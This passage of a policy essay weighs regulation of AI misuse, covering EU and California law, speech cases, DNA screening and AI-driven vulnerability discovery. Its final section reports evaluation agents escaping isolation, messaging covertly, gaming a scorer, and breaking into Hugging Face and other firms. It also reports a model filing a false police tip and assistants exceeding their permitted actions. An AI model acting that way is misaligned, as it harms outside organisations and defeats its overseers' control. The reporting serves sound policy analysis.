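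Toh and Jain concede that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that weights leak, and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They claim only that frontier models would spread less often and at greater expense. The best open-weight models are months behind the frontier, so the scheme might bring only a short delay unless other countries adopted similar rules. That delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix software or prepare vaccines.

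### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, borrows much of its approach from product safety law, which is usually written with careless customers in mind rather than malicious ones. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

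Misuse in this sense doesn't require bad intent. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its assistant, Copilot, and an employee at a customer company does so anyway. The employee may only want to save time, but the employer would have changed the system's purpose to one the Act classes as high-risk, and could take on the legal duties of a provider.

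It is less obvious whether deliberate crime counts. The definition doesn't mention motive, and some crimes are foreseeable. Anyone who offers a good writing tool to millions of people can expect a few of them to write fraudulent emails with it. But European machinery law has long used a very similar phrase, usually to cover workers who take shortcuts, such as reaching into a machine to clear a jam. A court that followed this history might read the phrase more narrowly.

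The Act's general duty to plan for foreseeable misuse also has limited reach. Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that providers must anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. The duty is part of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. The EU has also postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

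The amending law that postponed them is also the best evidence that foreseeable misuse can include crime. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) called the ban "direct fallout" from a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

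The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems built to make such images, as well as any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without much technical modification and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". People who make such images generally do so on purpose, and doing so is often a crime. The phrase therefore clearly covers malicious users in this part of the Act, and it would be odd if the same words excluded them elsewhere.

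During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final law partly reflects this view. Under the legislators' explanation in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards must account for foreseeable workarounds that don't require significant technical modification. A provider therefore has to plan for a well-known jailbreak but probably not for someone retraining the model. It must also respond reasonably when it learns of misuse. What is reasonable depends partly on how it released the system, so a developer that published the weights may have to do less, because it can no longer change every copy.

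The recitals add that providers may keep developing the technical ability to generate images. Lawmakers chose to require safeguards rather than ban the capability.

The ban on using these systems is narrower. It applies only to "deployers" who set out to make the forbidden material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A man at home who makes such pictures of a neighbour may break criminal law, but he wouldn't break this part of the AI Act. The Act affects him mainly by requiring the provider to plan for such misuse.

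### The misuse defence in product liability

Courts have dealt with similar questions for decades. In American product liability law, which decides when a manufacturer must pay for an injury, a company can defend itself by showing that the customer misused the product in a way the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Foreseeable misuse is generally a weaker defence. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that General Motors had to consider collisions when designing its cars, because crashes are predictable even though they aren't part of a car's intended use.

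Courts have been more reluctant to blame manufacturers for other people's deliberate crimes. In 1982 somebody put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and killed seven people around Chicago. The Food and Drug Administration then required tamper-resistant packaging for such medicines. When another woman died from poisoned Tylenol in 1986, a federal court rejected a claim against the manufacturer, whose packaging met the new standard.

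Like the packaging rule, the EU's image ban makes a company plan for a known kind of offender but doesn't demand protection that nobody could defeat. Without a specific rule, a victim would have to persuade a court that the developer should have anticipated the crime, and that the product still counted as a cause of the injury despite the criminal's own choice.

Lawmakers can still make companies plan for criminals by holding the companies liable for the losses. Anderljung and Hazell cite an American law that lets customers dispute fraudulent credit card charges above $50. Banks have to absorb much of that loss, so they have good reason to invest in security. The method works because card fraud is frequent and each loss is small enough for a bank to pay. An AI developer couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, so liability would deter it less than the size of that damage suggests.

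### Systemic risk in the EU

A general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, so intended purpose is a poor guide to regulating it. For the most capable models, the AI Act uses "systemic risk" instead. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It also significantly affects the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable damage to things like public health and security.

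As Toh and Jain note, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, and to assess and reduce the risks. The preamble to the Act mentions intentional misuse among the dangers to consider. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply, and asks them to examine four risks in particular:

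- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of control

Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation usually need someone with bad intentions, so developers who follow the Code can't assume that all their users mean well.

The definition protects imperfectly against misuse because it ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could be surpassed by newer ones and still be just as useful to a poisoner. The fixed computation threshold helps because it doesn't change automatically as models improve, but it can miss a smaller model trained by better methods.

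### Public information in California's law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

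- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The legislature's findings list "malicious uses" as a source of catastrophic risk, and the weapons clause is plainly written with a user who wants to kill in mind. The cyberattack clause, however, could cover a hacker who gives a model one order and leaves it unsupervised, but might not cover one who directs the attack step by step, because a human was supervising and the statute doesn't require the supervisor to be well-meaning. If courts read it literally, California's definition would miss some of the most ordinary ways of using a model to attack a computer network.

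The law's definition also excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people could find that information in "a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model (the statute's term for a general-purpose model). A California Legislature analysis lists this among the exemptions that amendments added to the bill.

A model that repeats a page from a public toxicology textbook would therefore add nothing to the catastrophic risk its developer has to manage. The developer may still have the model refuse, since the exclusion only affects which risks it must assess. The developer can't excuse a dangerous answer because a rival's chatbot gives the same one, since the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply to an agent that carries out an attack, even by a published method.

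The exclusion is harder to apply when a model does more than repeat public information. Suppose it collects facts from forty scientific papers, works out which are wrong and adapts the result to the user's equipment. Every fact may be public, but the finished plan exists nowhere else in a similar form, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. A model that translated an obscure paper and explained its jargon would be harder to classify. The statute doesn't specify how similar the public version has to be, or how easily an ordinary person must be able to find it.

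## The case for regulating conduct and leaving general knowledge open

Some people would take the idea behind California's exclusion for public information much further. They want the law to punish crimes and supervise businesses that use AI in risky settings, but otherwise leave general-purpose models and general knowledge alone. Most of them accept that some users are malicious, but doubt that restricting a general tool will stop those users for long.

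### Regulating the use

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made the basic argument in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause or enable critical harm. Howard objected that the creator of a model, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, can't ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm (quoted in Willison, 2024). He expected that if creators were liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make such tools. He wanted lawmakers to instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

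*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives a legal version of the argument. One model can write children's stories, screen tenants and debug software. These uses raise different concerns and share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and training computation, which are poor predictors of harm. A compute threshold might miss a misinformation bot trained with little compute but cover a harmless climate model.

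Companies can also design around a technical rule. European law on genetically modified crops covers plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to breed crops with similar commercial traits that may be at least as risky. A rule based on the crop's effects would have been harder to avoid.

Regulating uses is most practical when the user is a hospital or a bank, which regulators can inspect and fine. A poisoner working at home has no licence to lose and is already breaking the law. Wang and her colleagues recognise this problem and would allow rules aimed at the technology itself if three conditions hold: regulating uses is impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They give bioweapons and loss of control as examples of catastrophic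 risks that may justify acting early. Their position is fairly close to that of Anderljung and Hazell, who start from the opposite worry.

Knives are a popular analogy because the same blade can be used to cook or to kill. But as Coglianese and Crum (2025) point out in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, many rules on knives apply before anyone is hurt. Many governments restrict switchblades, airlines keep knives out of the cabin, and hospitals count their scalpels after surgery. Coglianese and Crum doubt that liability after the event would work well for general-purpose AI, because monitoring and enforcement are so difficult. They would require developers and users to manage risks actively. The analogy also fails for the most extreme harms, because a person with a knife can kill only a limited number of people and a knife can't give its owner new knowledge.

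### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that restrictions can't permanently keep a dangerous ability away from criminals. If they could, they might still be worthwhile. Toner accepts that a few malicious users could cause a catastrophe with advanced models. But an attacker only needs a model good enough to help a novice engineer smallpox, say, and the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly after the first developer reaches it.

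Suppose the first such model costs C₀ to build, attackers can afford C₁, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. The delay before attackers can build their own is then:

T = log(C₀/C₁) / log r

With invented figures of $100 million for C₀, $100,000 for C₁ and 10 for r, the delay is three years. A control that made the model ten times more expensive to copy would add only one year. The delay would end sooner if a developer published a capable enough open-weight model. To keep the ability scarce, governments would have to watch more people and smaller computers every year.

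Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Software companies could build the newest AI defences into ordinary products, and governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems. Governments could also prepare for engineered diseases by stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and funding antivirals that work against many viruses. Toner offers these ideas as sketches, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She also supports keeping new frontier models private for a while and running uplift trials for early warning, because both lengthen the buffer.

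She acknowledges that this could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats might arrive within a few years, and overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may take too long. She also does not apply the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines smarter than they are. Someone could therefore agree with her entirely about misuse and still want a capability cap.

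The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also treat resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, sets a high bar for "extraordinary" measures, by which they mean those that act before anyone has demonstrated the harm, restrict people who didn't cause it, or bypass normal democratic processes. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

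One of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough, that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

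Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on AI would gain a few months at most. If they're right, restrictions achieve little, but defenders also have only those few months to get ready. A hospital can install a patch in that time if somebody has written one, but building a new vaccine factory would take much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government has been bad at funding and coordinating these defences. They want it to improve, which would help against other technological dangers too. A government that neither restricts models nor builds the defences would leave the public less safe than one that did either.

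### Knowledge as protected speech

Restricting knowledge also faces a constitutional objection in the United States, because the First Amendment protects speech, including much dangerous speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication. He didn't think anyone could build a bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help another country get one sooner, and that the harm from wrongly allowing publication could be irreversible.

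Other publications then printed similar information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, and the magazine ran the article that November. So a judge was willing to restrain speech in advance when the possible harm was extreme, but the restraint lasted only about six months. The ruling also carries little weight as precedent because it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge.

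In *Bernstein v. United States*, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the requirement that he get a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. He needed one because the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him two to one, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules first, so the panel's ruling never became binding.

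Kapoor and Narayanan treat the encryption dispute as a warning, since encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. But the panel's reasoning applies better to research papers and readable programs than to a model's weights, because people don't learn ideas by reading billions of numbers. A court might still protect weights for another reason.

First Amendment protection weakens when a speaker means to help a criminal. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people in Maryland for money, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual from Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't bar the suit. Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. The company later settled and stopped selling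 the book.

Congress went through a similar argument about bomb-making. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft, Kapoor and Narayanan recount, would have criminalised distributing any such information on the internet. The version that became law in 1999, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), is much narrower. It covers teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and it applies in two situations:

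- The speaker intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The speaker knows that the particular person receiving it intends to use it that way.

A chemistry teacher can legally explain why some fertilisers explode. If she knows one of her students is planning a bombing and explains this to him anyway, she could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### Whether an intent test can work for a chatbot

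Suppose the student asks a chatbot instead. The model isn't a legal person and can't go to prison. The student hasn't taught anyone the information he asked for, so this law probably doesn't apply to him, though prosecutors could charge him with attempt or conspiracy if he went further. The developer is the only other party who might be liable.

A developer with a billion users can be almost sure that some of them are planning violence, but it usually doesn't know which. In a related area, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that social media companies were not liable for aiding a terrorist attack just because they knew that the group behind it used their services. An AI company would also be unlikely to concede, as Paladin did, that it wants criminals as customers.

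The company might gain the necessary knowledge if a user described his plan and an employee read the conversation. But a test based only on knowledge gives companies a reason not to read conversations. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring reasonable monitoring and safeguards regardless of what the company knows, which would mean regulating the tool after all.

An intent test works better against someone who adapts a model for crime and sells it to criminals, since the advertisements alone may prove intent. It does little about the case people worry about most, in which an ordinary chatbot gives a murderer useful advice.

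Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. If higher courts ruled that they aren't, governments would have more room to regulate chatbots' answers than books. Even if the answers counted as speech, a company could still choose to have its model refuse requests, but a government order to refuse would raise constitutional difficulties.

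### Controlling the physical steps

Like Anderljung and Hazell, Wang and her colleagues see promise in controls on physical materials. They describe a "risk chain" for bioweapons that runs from a bad intention through an idea, a genetic sequence and a living organism to testing and release. The later stages require materials, equipment and practical skill, and the attacker has to get some of these from other people. Governments can put controls at those stages without limiting what anyone may read.

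The best example is DNA synthesis screening. A laboratory sends a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Before filling the order, the company can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it. If a school orders part of the smallpox genome, the company should at least call the school first.

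When 2026 began, no US federal statute required companies to screen their orders, although many did so voluntarily. The Biden administration had required researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make screening compulsory in the United States. Until such laws take effect, a buyer refused by one company can try another that doesn't screen.

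AI might also weaken the controls. Wang and colleagues list three ways: a model could combine several early stages of the work into one, reduce the time and cost of the rest, or find a route that uses ordinary, uncontrolled materials. The last seems the most worrying for screening, which depends on recognising what is dangerous. A team led by Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that AI could redesign toxins so that screening programs often missed them. After their makers issued a patch, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is encouraging, but the researchers found the weakness before any attacker is known to have used it, and screeners can't count on that happening every time.

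### When no step is visible

Physical controls fail if an attack needs only ordinary materials. Bostrom imagines such a case in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Real nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, but in his scenario anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep those materials away from everyone, and a few people among billions would use them.

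His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The danger arises because, at present, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have a very wide range of motives.

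In such a world, punishment would come too late and there might be no defense to build. Even controls that stopped nearly every attempt might not be enough. Bostrom considers restricting the technology itself, but doubts this would generally be practical. He also describes a far more intrusive option, in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones that computers and officials monitor for signs of an attack.

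This complicates the liberty argument for open knowledge, because a society that let everyone learn the easy method might end up needing to watch everyone. It also complicates the case for restricting models, which would only postpone the problem if other developers could soon reach the same ability. Toner urges advocates of restriction not to imply that they want total surveillance when they don't.

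Nobody knows whether any biological weapon is as easy to make as the bomb Bostrom imagined. At present a biological attacker generally needs equipment and skill, which favours physical controls. But an attack on software needs nothing physical except a computer, so software is a good place to test whether defenders can adapt in time.

### What happened to software in 2026

AI made security flaws much easier to find in 2026. By mid-November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 flaws newly catalogued that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The firm attributes most of the increase to AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that part of the increase comes from record-keeping, because the organisations that catalogue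 flaws have expanded and added old ones.

Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, and VulnCheck found that this share had held steady. A steady share of twice as many flaws still means roughly twice as many attacks to defend against. The firm had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones by mid-November, compared with nearly 500 in the first half of the year. If the two counts are comparable, the monthly rate more than doubled after June. Whether exploitation has risen much depends on which list is used, though. The US government's list is much shorter and had grown by only around 200 out of roughly 95,000 flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

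There is better evidence that AI has mainly helped defenders find flaws first. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that one July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 flaws, up from 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier, and that Google itself had found 401 of the 433. Google can pay engineers to fix what its models find, and Chrome updates itself on most people's computers.

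Attackers are getting faster too. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Clubic describes a supermarket refrigeration controller in which VulnCheck had published 14 flaws. Someone tried to exploit one of them within an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US government's database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March, so the shops' best options were to take the devices off the public internet and plan to replace them.

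### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing is close to a deliberate adaptation buffer. Under this programme, Anthropic gives selected security researchers its frontier models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
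| Outside security firms' reviews | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Released fixes | 629 |

The models are evidently good at finding flaws, since the outside firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. But maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, and others had not been through the outside review and may have been wrong. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report.

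An independent count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck is less favorable. He found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 reported but not yet fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. The ledger and the dashboard have disagreed before. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing Receipts* reports that the ledger's public records showed far fewer than the 421 fixes Anthropic then claimed.

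False reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had examined 34 of them, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

Even when only Anthropic and the maintainer know about an unfixed flaw, other people with capable models can find it. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI found a security bug and a different researcher then found it independently. The developers now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. If many known flaws are still unfixed when attackers get comparable models, defenders will have failed to use much of the buffer.

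### The PHP emergency

Defenders faced a harder test in October with PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Its developers had known about an underlying flaw since 2024 but hadn't found a way to exploit it or a good way to fix it. The security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's models on 30 July and had identified an exploitable vulnerability by 11 August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. OpenAI calls this sort of head start for defenders the "Defender's Window", much the same idea as Toner's buffer.

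Details of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the PHP Foundation released its fixes a day ahead of schedule. Amazon later found that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release. The Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and Australia's cybersecurity agency took their websites offline as a precaution. The Australian site carried the agency's advice on the problem.

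Nearly a week after the release, 11.2 million PHP services showed a fixed version and 32.5 million still appeared vulnerable, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). The second figure is probably too high, because some suppliers fix software without changing its version number. But updating had already slowed sharply after two busy days, and many servers ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported.

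About three weeks after the release, the mass break-ins people feared hadn't appeared. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) counts millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed successes, mostly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. One intruder got into a network affiliated with the US government. Other thefts may still come to light, since an attacker could have copied passwords from a server's memory before its owner installed the patch.

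Supporters of adaptation can fairly call this a success, since defenders found the flaws first and the damage was limited. But the defenders were also lucky, because to take over a server, an attacker generally had to know how its build of PHP arranged its memory, which is hard to discover from outside. If the attack had worked equally well everywhere, tens of millions of unpatched services would have been vulnerable.

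The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Neither harsher punishment for hackers nor restrictions on AI models would have given it more staff. If governments choose to leave general-purpose models open and rely on defenders to adapt, somebody will have to pay to maintain widely used software that has few funders.

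## Harm that needs no malicious user

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without anyone at OpenAI asking them to, and Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed break-ins by their own models. A rule written for malicious users may do little in such cases because, unlike in October's deliberate attacks on PHP servers, there is no criminal to identify, turn away or punish. Chatbots may also harm the people who use them, as several American states now allege in court.

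### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems, and each requires the model to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 problems that none of its models had ever solved, and some may have no solution. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. It had also switched off the filters that stop its public models from helping with attacks, to measure the most the models could do, as OpenAI (2026) explained when it first disclosed the incident.

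The agents found a way to use a shared store of software packages to leave one another messages and reach the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board that week and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

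METR and Redwood found that the agents had needed only about four hours to work out how to produce the flag for any problem without solving it. OpenAI first described the attack as a search for answers, but the most common reason the agents gave for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept the cheat. They had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

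One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents called the activity unethical and took no part. OpenAI concluded that the agents were misaligned in that they cheated, kept working on problems that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. Training had rewarded similar cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat.

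OpenAI also found fault with its own safeguards. When it later tested models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI already used elsewhere, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A security tool had already raised an alert about the message board on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

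The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that a similar breach at a bank or hospital could be more serious.

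Researchers also found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and OpenAI admitted it hadn't publicly disclosed its agents' part in the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further cases, though their link to OpenAI is less certain. In September, OpenAI also apologised for an agent hacking an Australian health data portal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*.

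### Break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

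In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a seventh run, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar.

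In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. By September it had concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model mention possible harm more often but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may also have been lucky, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

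Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If agents failed at that rate in ordinary work, a company whose customers gave them a million tasks a day would have more than 40 incidents daily. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, since these models had instructions to hack something and ran without the usual filters. But at this scale even a small failure rate matters, just as a small share of malicious users does.

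Meta has confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google has confirmed similar break-ins, which affected three companies according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

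In October Anthropic disclosed incidents in which nobody had asked for an attack. In one, it had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

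The instructions had barred the model from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Police records show the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police in the following week. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to "a person" who knows the information is false, so it is a poor fit for a tip written by a model.

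Other models submitted a real government form, ran commands on a university's server when its public tool failed, and obtained data that a local government normally sells. In most of these cases, a model that couldn't complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Anthropic says the effects were minimal, but outsiders can't easily check this because it hasn't named most of the organisations, some of which asked it not to.

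Similar things happen with products people already use. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

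### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious alleged harms involve chatbots that only talk. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

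The states still have to prove these allegations. There is separate evidence that chatbots can give poor health advice. The Washington Post tested ChatGPT Health, which analyses data from fitness apps, and medical experts found its alarming assessments unfounded, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026). A bad assessment could frighten someone, but the tests didn't measure how many users were harmed.

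Suicides are even harder to attribute to chatbots. Around nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among a billion users, that would be about 90,000 deaths even if chatbots had no effect, so counting the users who died would reveal little about whether chatbots change the risk. But if chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause about 900 deaths a year, far more harm than anyone has established from the agents' break-ins, and if they lowered it by 1%, they would prevent as many. Courts can look for better evidence in the conversations before a particular death.

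The allegation about violence differs from the others because a user who plans to hurt someone is malicious. The rest of the complaint mostly concerns people who needed protection from a product they were using as intended.

### Which rules would have helped

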